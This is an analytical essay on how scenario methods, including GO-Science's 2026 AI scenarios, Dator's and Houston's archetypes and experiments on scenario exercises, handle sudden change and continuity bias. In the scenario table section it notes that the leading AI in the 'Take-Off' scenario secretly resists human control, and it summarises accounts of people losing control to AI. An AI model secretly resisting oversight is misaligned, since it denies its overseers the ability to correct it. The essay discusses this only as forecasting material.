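In *Take-Off*, AI systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Automated AI research leads to rapid self-improvement, which compresses decades of scientific progress into years. The scenario is slightly less extreme than the old wildcard but is driven by the same feedback, and GO-Science now includes it as one of five main scenarios for the same year, 2030.

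GO-Science says it used the same method, so the method can't explain this change. The evidence changed, and with it the top of the capability scale, which was early AGI in 2024 and, in 2026, systems that beat experts in nearly all cognitive abilities. A combination can include only values on the scale, so GO-Science allowed for take-off when it decided where the scale should end.

The table shows what happens to AI capability in both sets and how each future got in.

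| Future | AI capability by 2030 | How it entered the set |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Disappoints* (2024) | Slow rise | Passed the check and the vote |
| *AI 'Wild West'* and *AI Disrupts the Workforce* (2024) | Moderate gains, or strong gains in narrow systems | Passed the check and the vote |
| *Unpredictable Advanced AI* and *Advanced AI on a Knife Edge* (2024) | Large rise | Passed the check and the vote |
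| Superintelligence (2024) | Explosive rise | Authors kept it outside as a wildcard |
| *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier* (2026) | Slowdown after 2028 | Authors' judgement, using the bottom of the scale |
| *Augmented Growth* (2026) | Trend continues | Authors added it to balance risks with opportunities |
| *Transformation Economy* (2026) | Trend continues | Authors' judgement, using the middle of the scale |
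| *Take-Off* (2026) | Very fast rise through automated research | Authors' judgement, using the top of the scale |

None of these futures clearly contains a jump in capability. *Take-Off* is most naturally read as a fast continuous take-off, since feedback drives it and feedback alone doesn't produce a jump. But the scenario mainly describes the world in 2030, with little about how AI got there. Much of that description could be the same whether AI rose quickly through every level of capability in 2028 or jumped from today's abilities in a single week. GO-Science deliberately focused on outcomes so that new models wouldn't quickly make the scenarios out of date. As a result, planners can't tell from the scenarios how much warning they would get.

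Sudden change does appear elsewhere in the 2026 set. Financial markets fall in 2028 in both scenarios with slow AI progress. In *Transformation Economy*, AI capability follows its trend, but the workforce undergoes large and sudden shifts from 2029 because AI has become good enough to replace remote workers. As in the 50-step task, steady improvement passes a threshold and the results change abruptly.

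GO-Science discusses jumps in capability mainly in its notes on what might happen between 2030 and 2040. After the slowdown in *Slow Burn*, developers look for new kinds of AI, and a sudden breakthrough could catch institutions unprepared. After *Transformation Economy*, the complete automation of AI research could suddenly produce systems far better than human experts. Both jumps are plausible and close to what Byrnes and Davidson have in mind. But they come after the scenarios end, so a department that tests its plans only against the world of 2030 will not test them against either jump.

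### What counts as continuing the trend

Even the middle scenarios of a set, which look like the neutral choice, require a decision about which trend continues. In GO-Science's two "continued" scenarios, AI can complete tasks that take an experienced person a month or longer. If METR's time horizon grew from 12 hours in February 2026 at the slow long-run rate, doubling every 196 days, it would reach about eleven working months by the start of 2030. If it doubled every 131 days, it would reach about eleven working years. Both fit "a month or longer", but a reader who pictures a month is assuming a considerable slowdown on METR's measure.

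GO-Science has good reason to be cautious, because most real work is messier than METR's tasks. It says its more capable scenarios are not a simple extrapolation from any one benchmark, but its three speeds still depend on a judgement about how benchmark results carry over to real work. Readers could reasonably move the middle scenarios towards *Take-Off* if they trust METR's trend more than GO-Science does, or towards *Slow Burn* if they trust it less.

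Even the lowest capability score on GO-Science's scale, 1, means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, so the scale has no place for AI that stops improving. One of the report's key findings is that AI capabilities will continue to increase, which it presents as a theme that recurs across the scenarios. Agreement between the five scenarios is not evidence for this finding, because GO-Science built it into all of them. The finding may well be correct, since a complete halt by 2030 would be surprising given the money going into AI.

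### Whether gradual scenarios leave out conflict

Some authors write a single scenario instead of a set. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any sudden gain in AI's abilities. They argue that all three serve people largely because they need people to take part. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can do the work, companies and states have less reason to look after people. In the milder version of this future, people stay rich but lose their influence. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

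Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different route to catastrophe. Smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses build up and weaken society until an event it would otherwise have survived causes it to collapse.

Jedlička criticises these two accounts for leaving out serious opposition. He points to the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters have gone on strike over AI and other opponents have gone on hunger strike. He imagines societies divided between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, and radicals who want to stop it. In his terms, a *social singularity* occurs when people's expectations about AI become powerful enough to redirect its development.

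Kasirzadeh's hypothesis includes an abrupt collapse, so the charge that social discontinuity disappears is wrong about her. She compares society to a glass that withstands growing pressure until it shatters. She also allows for temporary recoveries, although society becomes more fragile overall. Jedlička's claim that her feedback loops only make things worse is better supported. In one loop, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it, so resistance adds to the problem instead of correcting it.

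Kulveit and colleagues also explain why they expect resistance to weaken. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If AI can replace them, a strike does the employer little harm. People could turn to the state for protection, but companies that profit from AI could use their growing wealth to influence the state. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have sometimes changed radically within a few years, but point out that all of those societies depended on people. Jedlička's examples all come from such societies, so they aren't direct evidence against this argument.

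The disagreement is largely about whether people will organise while employers and governments still need them, or only after they have lost their leverage. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and collapse before AI can do everything. If that is right, many people will feel prosperous during the years when they could still resist effectively. Jedlička could reply that people don't need to lose income before they act. His example is a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail. Fear of AI could also mobilise people early, as some current protests suggest, though he concedes that these are far too small to stop AI.

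They also disagree about whether countries can take different paths. Jedlička thinks the European Union's labour protections might soften the shock and China's government might control AI more tightly, so disempowerment need not be worldwide. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and organisations that hold back to lose out to those that don't. Much depends on the strength of this competitive pressure, which neither side measures.

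Jedlička is also not quite fair to say that these accounts extrapolate current trends. Kulveit and colleagues expect one of the steadiest trends in economics to break. Workers have received about 60% of US output for over a century, and in this future their share falls towards zero. Kulveit and colleagues do rule out sudden gains in AI's abilities, but they do so to show that people could lose control even without them. This premise isn't a forecast that progress will be smooth, so it isn't evidence of continuity bias.

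Jedlička's criticism holds only on coverage, since neither of these two papers develops a future in which a backlash stops or reverses the spread of AI. Jedlička doesn't write one either, and he admits that he has not turned his ideas into a systematic procedure for building scenarios. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before an uprising interrupted them, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order. His paper gives scenario writers good questions, but no way to decide which answers to include in a set of scenarios.

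### What the official sets cover

Official scenarios now include rapid transformation, so the complaint that they ignore it is out of date. The British set includes a take-off, as do the five scenarios published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, which range from a plateau to a take-off. Critics would do better to examine what each set combines with a take-off. The table gives GO-Science's scores for its 2026 scenarios, and a high displacement score means that AI replaces many workers.

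| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Slow Burn* | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| *Open Frontier* | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| *Augmented Growth* | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| *Transformation Economy* | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| *Take-Off* | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Six scales with five values each allow 15,625 combinations, so any set of five scenarios will leave out nearly all of them. But *Take-Off*, the only scenario with very fast progress, also has the worst possible scores for security and cooperation. The leading AI secretly resists human control during an arms race between the United States and China. If a policy fails in this scenario, it is unclear whether the speed of progress, the AI's resistance or the arms race caused the failure. A second take-off scenario with safe systems and good cooperation would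 help separate these causes. It would also make it harder for readers to assume that fast progress must end in disaster.

The set also lacks a future in which AI becomes extremely capable but few organisations use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology makes such a future quite plausible, at least for a while. GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI will spread further because people find it more useful and trust it more, though it acknowledges that laws, costs or habits could prevent this. Much like the objections in the example with 27 combinations, this assumption excludes an unusual future on the basis of a link that usually holds.

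Jedlička's criticism applies to this set too, though for a different reason. No political movement halts AI development in any of the five scenarios, although there are mass protests in *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off* and strong opposition to AI in *Slow Burn*. The opposition in *Slow Burn* discourages some organisations from using AI, but shortages of computing power and data and the limits of current designs slow the technology itself. GO-Science sensibly leaves out any new action by the British government so that departments can test their own policies against the scenarios, but this rules out one of the main ways public anger could change events in Britain. *Augmented Growth* does include a milder kind of correction, in which dangerous accidents lead countries to agree on safety standards.

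Users can also narrow a set of scenarios after it is finished. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios to test its plans for the health service. It assumed high AI capability and kept only *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off*, because it considered the important question to be how the health service would use advanced AI. This removed both scenarios in which progress slows. The department may well be right that advanced AI is coming, but a hospital programme that depends on it could waste a lot of money if the AI arrives ten years late, and the department can't test for that risk with the three remaining scenarios.

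## How archetype methods work and what tests of them show

A group using the two-axis method or morphological analysis can drop a discontinuity before settling on its final set of scenarios. Archetype methods prevent this by fixing the kinds of future in advance. An *archetype* is a generic pattern of change, such as growth or collapse, and the group must write at least one scenario for each archetype, even if no member finds it likely.

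### Dator's four piles

The best-known archetypes come from Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii at Manoa. Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, recalls that he began by assuming there was one true future, which good data and models would reveal. Instead he met many confident accounts that contradicted one another, although each made sense if he accepted its premises. He therefore began to study people's images of the future. He collected them from company plans, politicians' statements, laws, science fiction, opinion polls and his own students, and decided that almost all of them belonged in one of four piles:

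- **Continued growth**: the economy keeps growing, as nearly all governments and organisations officially expect.
- **Collapse**: society falls to a lower level of development or dies out, for example through war, a pandemic or a shortage of resources.
- **Discipline**: people give up endless growth, because they think it harmful or impossible, and organise life around values such as religion or love of the land.
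- **Transformation**: technologies such as artificial intelligence and genetic engineering change life itself, and humanity takes a "posthuman" form.

Dator set aside images of a world that never changes, and the belief that the future is in God's hands. *Jim Dator's Alternative Futures and the Path to IAF's Aspirational Futures* (Bezold, 2009) reports that he had by then been using the four archetypes for three decades.

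Four is a less natural number than this suggests. In the Association of Professional Futurists' *Collapse Rings Many Changes*, Wendy Schultz recalls that the original Hawaiian set also had a "green" future and later gained a spiritual transformation. Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues, in *Scenario Archetypes*, found more than 450 scenarios published between 1997 and 2011 and sorted over 160 of them with a different scheme, whose main types include "business as usual" and "barbarization". Fergnani and Song (2020), in *The six scenario archetypes framework*, drew six archetypes from 140 science fiction films. The archetypes people find depend on the material they sort and the questions they have in mind.

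All these piles also contain only what people have imagined. If a quarter of the images describe a collapse, we learn something about the people who made them, but we can't use that share to estimate how often societies collapse. A kind of change that nobody had written about would not appear in any pile.

### Why Dator insists on all four

Dator has found that most people, when first asked about the future, describe the present continuing as it is. If times are good, they expect good times and don't want to plan for bad ones. If terrorism dominates the news, they expect it to dominate the future. He therefore wants everyone to spend time in at least one future that differs substantially from the present. A set can have more than four scenarios (one he used with students of space exploration had five, two of them about growth), but he advises against leaving out any of the four types.

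His experience with clients shows why a fixed rule helps. For most of his career, people refused to consider the collapse of their own organisation or community, and even some futurists who used similar archetypes left collapse out to please them. After the financial crisis of 2008, collapse became almost the official view in some circles. A group that chooses its futures freely will tend to follow the prevailing mood. It may also have a technical reason to leave out sudden change. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) used morphological analysis to build ten scenarios for the next thousand years and deliberately excluded moments of discontinuity.

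In Dator's exercise, the organisers divide people into groups of up to ten and give each group one future, without showing it the others. They tell participants to accept this future and not to argue about whether it will happen. Participants work out what most people would do all day, which of today's problems would be gone and which new ones would replace them. After this, they judge how probable and desirable the future is, and list five things to do now to bring about its good parts or prevent its bad ones. In August 2006 Dator's centre staged this for more than 500 people who were helping to plan for Hawaii in 2050. It used sounds, objects and actors to turn four large rooms into four futures, and each participant spent 45 minutes in each of two rooms.

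This makes it hard to dismiss a strange future before thinking about it. The method is less suitable for estimating probabilities, because participants give their estimates just after spending a long time picturing one future in detail.

Dator makes a much stronger claim about probability. He writes that "in the long run, all four generic forms have equal probabilities of happening", but offers no data for this. Taken literally, his claim gives a posthuman society a 25% chance. It also makes the odds depend on the number of archetypes, because someone who preferred six could argue in the same way that each had a 17% chance. The claim is more sensible as a rule that a group should think equally hard about all four.

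### The Houston version

Andy Hines and his colleagues at the University of Houston turned Dator's stories about the world into patterns that could apply to any subject, or *domain*. Hines (2020) explains in *Evolution of Framework Foresight* that they treat a domain as a system, meaning "the way things are done or the established rules of the game". The archetypes describe what happens to those rules. Hines uses the example of automated vehicles ten years ahead.

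| Archetype | What happens to the system | Automated vehicles after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Present trends continue without major disruption | More trials, mostly in large cities, with disputes over standards |
| Collapse | The established way of doing things stops working | Hacks, accidents and a public backlash put the idea on hold |
| New equilibrium | A major challenge forces the system to adapt so that it can keep its basic structure | Safety problems slow growth, and rivals agree on standards for a relaunch |
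| Transformation | New rules replace the old ones | Regional coalitions run the first working systems, and several cities start ride-sharing projects |

Houston's archetypes differ from Dator's in meaning as well as name. Dator's "discipline" is a society with different values, while Houston's "new equilibrium" is the old system after some concessions. Dator's "transformation" produces a new kind of human being, while Houston's can be any change in technological, political or economic rules.

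A Houston project begins by defining the domain, including the question, geographical area and end date. The team then describes how the domain works now, as a baseline, and looks for anything that might disturb it. The team typically collects 75 to 150 trends, along with early signs of change, disputed issues, published forecasts and the plans of important organisations. It groups this material into about a dozen *drivers*, forces likely to change the domain. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) recommends six to eight in its guide to the technique, so that the scenarios don't become too complicated. The team works out how each driver would develop under each archetype, and uses the results to write the four stories. It then works out what each story would mean for the client, considers possible responses, and chooses indicators to watch.

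Houston places the stories in time using the Three Horizons framework, which the consultancy McKinsey created and futurists later reworked. The first horizon is the current system over the next three to five years. The second is a period of disruption that ends after about ten years, a figure Hines admits is arbitrary. The third is the next system, which can come at any time after that. Houston puts the baseline in the first horizon, collapse and new equilibrium in the second, and transformation in the third.

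Clients often ask which of the four futures they should focus on. Houston answers with a quick exercise in which participants rate each scenario on how likely it is and how unprepared they are for it. About 80% of the time, the scores are very similar. Hines takes this as a reason to pay attention to every future. It could just as well mean that people can't distinguish the probabilities of four scenarios in a 30-to-60-minute workshop session.

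### Software development to 2032

An invented example shows how the technique works on AI. It covers commercial software development in Europe and North America up to 2032. The current rules are roughly that people decide what a program should do, AI writes much of the code, engineers check it, and the company that sells the program is responsible for its faults.

The next step is to find what would break these rules. One candidate is the checking, which might not keep up with the number of changes. If engineers can read every proposed change today, AI doubles the number of changes each year, and better tools let people read 20% more each year, then after six years there will be 64 times as many changes and people will be able to read three times as many, or about 5% of the total. Both trends are smooth, but together they make the checking rule unworkable.

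The table takes four drivers and gives each an outcome under every archetype.

| Driver | Baseline | Collapse | New equilibrium | Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Longer tasks every year | Writes far more code than anyone can check | As much as in the baseline, but the law limits its use | Builds and maintains whole systems |
| Checking | Engineers read the riskiest changes | Approval becomes a formality | Licensed engineers sign for critical software | AI systems check one another |
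| Security | Repairs roughly keep up with attacks | One flaw spreads to thousands of products | Certified tools and slower releases | Programs repair themselves within minutes |
| Jobs | Fewer beginners, more supervisors | Too few people understand the old code | A smaller profession with more authority | Hardly anyone works as a programmer |

In the baseline, companies in 2032 still employ engineers to specify and approve software, though the teams are smaller and produce much more. To make this believable, the writer has to explain how the engineers cope with the volume. In this scenario, they read only the changes that could do serious damage and leave the rest to automated tests.

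The collapse begins in 2029, when attackers find a flaw that coding systems have copied into hospital and payment software. Companies have dismissed the people who knew the older code, so repairs take months, and many firms stop updating their programs for fear of making things worse. In this scenario, the established way of making software has failed, though AI itself may be as capable as ever.

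The same attack could lead to a new equilibrium. Governments and insurers demand that a licensed engineer sign off on any software used in hospitals, banks and power stations. AI companies accept slower releases because they would otherwise face a ban. People still approve the code and companies still answer for it, so the old structure survives, though with stricter checks and slower releases.

In the transformation scenario, by 2032 customers describe what they need and AI immediately writes, tests and runs a program for them. Most businesses have stopped buying standard software. The law now holds the AI supplier responsible for faults, because no one else has seen the code.

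The team then maps the paths between these futures. Licensing could lead to transformation if the automatic tests written for the licensed engineers became so good that regulators trusted them more than the engineers. Collapse could also lead to transformation if companies threw out code that nobody understood and had AI write everything again. Or customers could switch to a much better system within a year, before any disaster or new law. Useful indicators would include the share of changes that no person reads, the number of entry-level jobs advertised, and the terms insurers set.

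The example also shows that the baseline is ambiguous, because it is supposed to continue both present trends and present rules. At METR's slow long-run rate, the time horizon of the best models would reach about twelve working years by the start of 2032. Today's rules would be very unlikely to stay in place if AI could do twelve years of an engineer's work on its own. If that trend continues and carries over to ordinary software work, the domain leaves the baseline without any jump. A team that wants to keep the rules therefore has to assume that the trend slows down or matters less than it seems to, and should state that assumption.

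### Archetypes filled from documents

Fergnani and Jackson (2019), in *Extracting scenario archetypes*, keep Dator's four futures but take the details from documents about the future. They use quantitative text analysis to extract material that belongs to each archetype, then write it up as full scenarios. In a case study on the future of work, they report that the algorithm found very rich material specific to each archetype. They say the method saves a great deal of time without making the scenarios worse.

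For software, an analyst could draw on thousands of company plans and articles instead of what workshop participants happened to remember. This should make each story fuller and give a future popular only with an obscure group of writers a better chance of being noticed. But the analyst chooses the four headings before the computer processes any documents, so the procedure can't add a fifth. It also misses whatever the documents leave out. If nearly all of them describe AI replacing programmers over twenty years, the transformation scenario will probably do the same. Fergnani and Jackson use "quality" to mean how good the scenarios are as scenarios, which is separate from whether anything like them happens.

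### What became of 78 scenario sets

Houston's team had long suspected that domains move through the archetypes in a typical order. Hines, Benoit and colleagues tested this on old scenario sets in *Mapping Archetype Scenarios across the Three Horizons* (2024). They found more than 100 sets, matched each scenario to an archetype, and kept the 78 sets in which every scenario fitted at least moderately well. They then judged how each domain had developed since the set's starting date, and which archetype best described the state it had reached.

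Only 25 of the sets had reached their end date. The other 53 had had less time to change, so it is better to look at the two groups separately.

| Where the domain had got to | All 78 sets | 25 finished sets | 53 unfinished sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 26 (33%) | 3 (12%) | 23 (43%) |
| Collapse | 22 (28%) | 7 (28%) | 15 (28%) |
| New equilibrium | 21 (27%) | 9 (36%) | 12 (23%) |
| Between collapse and new equilibrium | 2 (3%) | 1 (4%) | 1 (2%) |
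| Transformation | 7 (9%) | 5 (20%) | 2 (4%) |

The seven transformed domains were South African politics after 1992, the chemical industry, agriculture, knowledge work, the internet, demand for broadband, and the subject of a 1996 set called *Airforce 2025*. Five passed through a new equilibrium before transforming. *Airforce 2025* passed through something between collapse and new equilibrium, and broadband went straight from the baseline to transformation. Counting only the finished sets, four of the five transformations passed through a new equilibrium, and the fifth was broadband.

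None came through a clear collapse. Hines says he and his colleagues had expected collapse to be the main route, because they thought only a crisis gives people the will to change. In *Loopy Change and the Matrix*, he now describes the usual path as stops and starts, in which people get frightened as change becomes more radical and retreat for a while.

There are too few cases to settle this. In the finished sets, leaving out the mixed case, four of the 13 domains that entered a new equilibrium went on to transformation, compared with none of the seven that entered a collapse. If both routes were equally likely to lead to transformation, all four transformations would come from the first group about 15% of the time. Domains that collapsed may also need longer to recover than the finished sets cover, which is only about twelve years on average.

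### How far to trust the coding

The result depends on coding that Hines and colleagues acknowledge is subjective. A member of the team reviewed each set, and one author then checked all the entries for consistency, but they don't report testing how often two people working separately would have agreed. They also found no clear guidance in the literature on when a domain has moved from one horizon to the next or completed a transformation, and they acknowledge that they may have labelled some collapses as new equilibria.

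Two of the finished sets cover the chemical industry, and they show how much room there is for disagreement about the coding. In the set Hines made for Dow Chemical in 2004, the industry was coded as having reached transformation by 2020. In the set he made for Arizona Chemical in 2011, it was coded as having reached a new equilibrium by 2021. Both codes can be right, because the later set starts from a later baseline and may define its futures differently. But Dow's transformation scenario included major breakthroughs in energy and raw materials that made the industry less dependent on hydrocarbons. In 2020 the industry still relied mainly on oil and gas for its raw materials, so a stricter judge could easily have decided that it had not reached transformation.

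Hines's own projects make up a large part of the sample, with 21 usable sets and four of the seven transformations. In the finished group, four of his eight sets reached transformation, compared with one of the other 17. If the five transformations had fallen at random among the 25 finished sets, there would have been only about a 2% chance that at least four were his. The difference may arise because he worked mostly for companies on particular industries, which may change faster than subjects such as state government or the world's energy supply. He also knew these domains well and may have noticed changes that others would miss. But he had helped write the futures against which the team judged events, and people may be too ready to see a future they once described. Without his projects, the rate of transformation in the finished sets falls from 20% to 6%.

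The team dropped sets that fitted the archetypes poorly, so the good fit of the remaining 78 doesn't show that the archetypes cover every kind of future. The team searched only in English, and many older sets were never made public. None of the 78 is about AI in general. The closest is one on autonomous vehicles, which had reached a new equilibrium.

Hines and colleagues compared each domain with the transformation its scenario writers had described, and they briefly concede that they may have missed transformations of a different kind. This is the worst problem for the study of discontinuity, because earlier writers would have failed to describe a real surprise. The study is therefore least able to detect the changes most relevant to continuity bias.

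In the study's favour, its results on collapse contradicted its authors' expectations, so they evidently didn't just code their own beliefs. They also published the path they assigned to every set, so outsiders can recount the results and find patterns such as the one in Hines's own projects. The study is a useful first attempt to compare archetypes with events, but its frequencies are too uncertain to use as probabilities.

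### A theory of gradual change

Every set of scenarios made with the Houston technique includes a transformation. But Hines and colleagues also propose that moving directly from baseline to transformation is too large a step, and that a domain needs a transitional stage first. For example, they think today's food system could become local and circular only after a period of shortages and new laws, or after a collapse caused by very high prices. The technique therefore includes radical change but leads its users to expect it late and in stages.

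They support this with history. Cars began to replace horses in the late nineteenth century, but the American landscape was not fully built around cars until the 1950s. France had no stable democracy until 1870, about eighty years after its revolution. They also cite John Kotter, who studied hundreds of companies that tried to transform themselves and found that few succeeded and that the process was usually slow. These examples are good reasons to expect institutions to change slowly, but they are weaker evidence about a technology, because persuading thousands of employees is a different problem from discovering a better algorithm.

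The measured length of a transition also depends on the starting date chosen. Critics of the Three Horizons have used Airbnb as an example of rapid disruption. Hines and colleagues reply that its roots go back to the couch-surfing of the late 1990s, so it could count as a thirty-year transition with a rapid take-off in the middle. They acknowledge that including the earliest signs of change makes every transformation look longer. By the same reckoning, a jump to AGI next year would complete a transition of more than seventy years, because researchers have pursued the idea since the 1950s, but that figure would not help anyone who had only a year to prepare.

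The results from Hines and colleagues don't establish that a transitional stage is necessary. One of the five finished transformations skipped it, and with so few cases the true share of direct moves could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 70%. The categories also make it easier to read a change as gradual. People nearly always try to adapt the old system while a new one is replacing it, and a coder looking back can call that period a new equilibrium. Hines and colleagues present their model as one of several ways in which change happens, and they discuss rival theories that contradict its steady direction. A team under pressure to finish a project may use the diagram and forget these qualifications.

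In an AI project, this could weaken the transformation scenario. A scenario about software in 2032 looks only six years ahead, which puts it in Houston's second horizon, where the standard diagram shows collapse and new equilibrium. A team that follows the diagram may still write a transformation for 2032 but limit it to early signs of the new system. The transformed world in the automated-vehicle example, for instance, has its first working systems and some city-centre projects after ten years. Companies already run driverless taxis in several American cities, yet few people would say the rules of road transport have changed.

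The latest version of the Houston method, in Hines's *Houston Archetype Technique Updated*, adds a second transformation scenario, and the 2024 paper allows for a third. In a set with one baseline, one collapse, one new equilibrium and three transformations, half the scenarios would describe radical change. Readers who treated that share as a probability would overestimate the chance of radical change, which is the opposite of continuity bias. All three transformations could still arrive slowly, after a transitional stage.

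### Whether transformation means a jump

The Houston definition of transformation requires only that new rules replace the old ones, whether that takes a week or a century. Unlike the definition of a discontinuity, it doesn't specify a metric, a trend or a time limit.

Sudden events can end up under a different archetype. Hines and colleagues retrospectively class the attacks of 11 September 2001, the financial crisis of 2008 and Covid as new equilibria, because each disrupted the system without destroying it. They class the change from horses to cars, which took decades, as a transformation. The archetypes differ in how much of the old system survives and hardly at all in speed. Schultz argues in the APF article that every transformation includes the collapse of something, so even by that measure the boundaries are unclear.

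The transformed software industry of 2032, like the world of GO-Science's *Take-Off*, could therefore result from either a steep, steady rise in AI's abilities or a jump within a single month. A team that wants its set of scenarios to include a jump has to write it into the story and state which measure jumps, by how much and how quickly.

For the same reason, the share of finished sets that reached transformation (20%) is not a base rate for discontinuities. The study gives no evidence that any of its five finished transformations was a very large jump, though some may have included smaller ones. South Africa's first democratic election, in 1994, gave most of the country's adults the vote for the first time. By that measure the change was abrupt, even though it followed years of negotiation.

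## Whether scenario exercises improve judgement

Gloor hopes that writing scenarios helps people notice what they have missed. This is a claim about psychology, so researchers can test it now by asking people for a judgement before and after a scenario exercise, or by comparing participants with people who saw no scenarios. According to *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention*, rigorous tests are surprisingly rare, and most of the literature consists of success stories that reveal little about when or why the method works. Existing experiments mostly measure confidence, opinions and the range of outcomes people consider. Few measure whether forecasts become more accurate, and hardly any examine accuracy about real discontinuities.

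### Wider ranges and greater confidence

Overconfident forecasters give ranges that are too narrow. *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) reports two experiments on whether scenarios correct this. MBA students chose strategic issues and forecast quantities such as market share or profit margin, giving a best estimate and a 90% range before and after a scenario exercise. Their ranges were wider afterwards. Schoemaker had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges partly because he asked them twice.

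Asking people to imagine extremes can also backfire. A note in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* reports that when Schoemaker asked people for reasons an extreme outcome might happen, their estimated ranges sometimes shrank because they didn't believe the reasons they came up with. A far-fetched story about a jump in AI could similarly leave readers more certain that no jump is coming.

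Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, had 186 psychology undergraduates read one scenario, two scenarios or, as a control, none. The students then forecast quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Students who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

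*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) treats the two results as contradictory and suggests that the control group or the students' familiarity with the subject may explain the difference. Another likely reason is that the experiments measured different things. Schoemaker measured the width of ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek's main result concerns how confident people said they were. Someone who has read two detailed stories may allow for more outcomes and still feel surer that they understand the subject.

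The wording of a request for forecasts can matter too. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) recruited 264 people with degrees through the website Prolific. They showed participants diagrams of the forces affecting British house prices and Covid deaths, along with the current figures. They then asked one group for "probable" high and low values for a date several months ahead, another for "plausible" values and the third for "surprising" ones.

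For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was about £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". The difference between "surprising" and "plausible" was 0.66 standard deviations for house prices, usually considered a medium effect, and 0.29 for Covid deaths. "Plausible" ranges were wider than "probable" ones by 0.27 standard deviations for house prices, but for Covid deaths the increase could easily be due to chance.

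The two-axis method usually calls for extreme but plausible outcomes, on the assumption that the word "plausible" lets people include outcomes they don't consider probable. If most people treat "plausible" and "probable" as near synonyms, a group can end up assuming continuity in its scenarios just by following the instructions. However, the participants in the study by Derbyshire and colleagues were not experts in either subject, and they completed only one step of the method, working alone for about twenty minutes.

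A wider range is not always a better one. Statisticians often score a range by adding its width to a penalty for missing:

score = width + (2/*α*) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

Lower scores are better, and *α* is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the range, which is 0.1 for a 90% range. Suppose a forecaster's ranges are 40 points wide and three outcomes in ten miss them, each by 10 points. The average miss across all outcomes is 3 points, so the average score is 40 + 20 × 3 = 100. Doubling the width catches every outcome and improves the score to 80. But if only one outcome in ten had missed, as expected for a 90% range, the score would have been 60 and doubling the width would have made it worse. Wider ranges therefore show that an exercise changed people's judgement, but we have to compare the ranges with the outcomes to know whether it helped.

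### How experts changed their advice

Phadnis and colleagues studied experts making recommendations about real investments. They ran day-long workshops for American transport agencies planning roads, railways and ports for the next thirty years. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners. Each expert first worked with one scenario and then learned how other groups had judged the same investments in different scenarios. The experts stated their recommendations and confidence before the workshop, after the first scenario and after seeing all the scenarios.

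Experts at an ocean port changed 70% of their judgements during the scenario exercise, but their average confidence barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%. An exercise at a state transport department had a similar result. There was no control group, so nobody knows how many answers would have changed without the exercise, as people often answer differently when asked the same question twice.

More worryingly, the first scenario moved the experts' general advice towards what suited it. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so an expert's scenario was no evidence about which future would happen. When experts at the port changed their judgement of an investment that was useful in their assigned scenario, the new judgement was more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. For investments that were wasteful in that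 scenario, 69% of changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall.

These figures may exaggerate the scenario's influence, because the same experts had just voted on which investments were useful in it. They might also have learned something about an investment by discussing it. But a reader who sees only *AI 2027* is in much the same position as an expert who has seen one scenario, and could start to favour policies that suit that future without any new evidence that it is likely.

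In a third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose between more and less flexible ways to fund 13 types of infrastructure. After considering several scenarios, they recommended the least flexible option 50% of the time, down from 65%. Keeping options open is a sensible response to uncertainty, though it can cost money or delay something urgent. The statistical test treated all 351 recommendations as independent, although each expert made 13, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests.

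*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, for example as gains instead of losses. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated the quality themselves. People who have worked through an elaborate method may rate their decision more highly for that reason alone.

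### Accuracy when nothing changes, and when something does

Scenarios can make forecasts less accurate. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested 68 business students on a forecasting course. The students saw twenty weeks of sales for each of six phones and tablets and forecast sales for the next week. The researchers generated the figures by adding random variation to a constant 125, so 125 was always the best forecast. One group saw only the sales figures. The others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, in mild or strong versions.

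| Group | Average distance from 125 |
|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 |
| Forecasting software | 10.7 |

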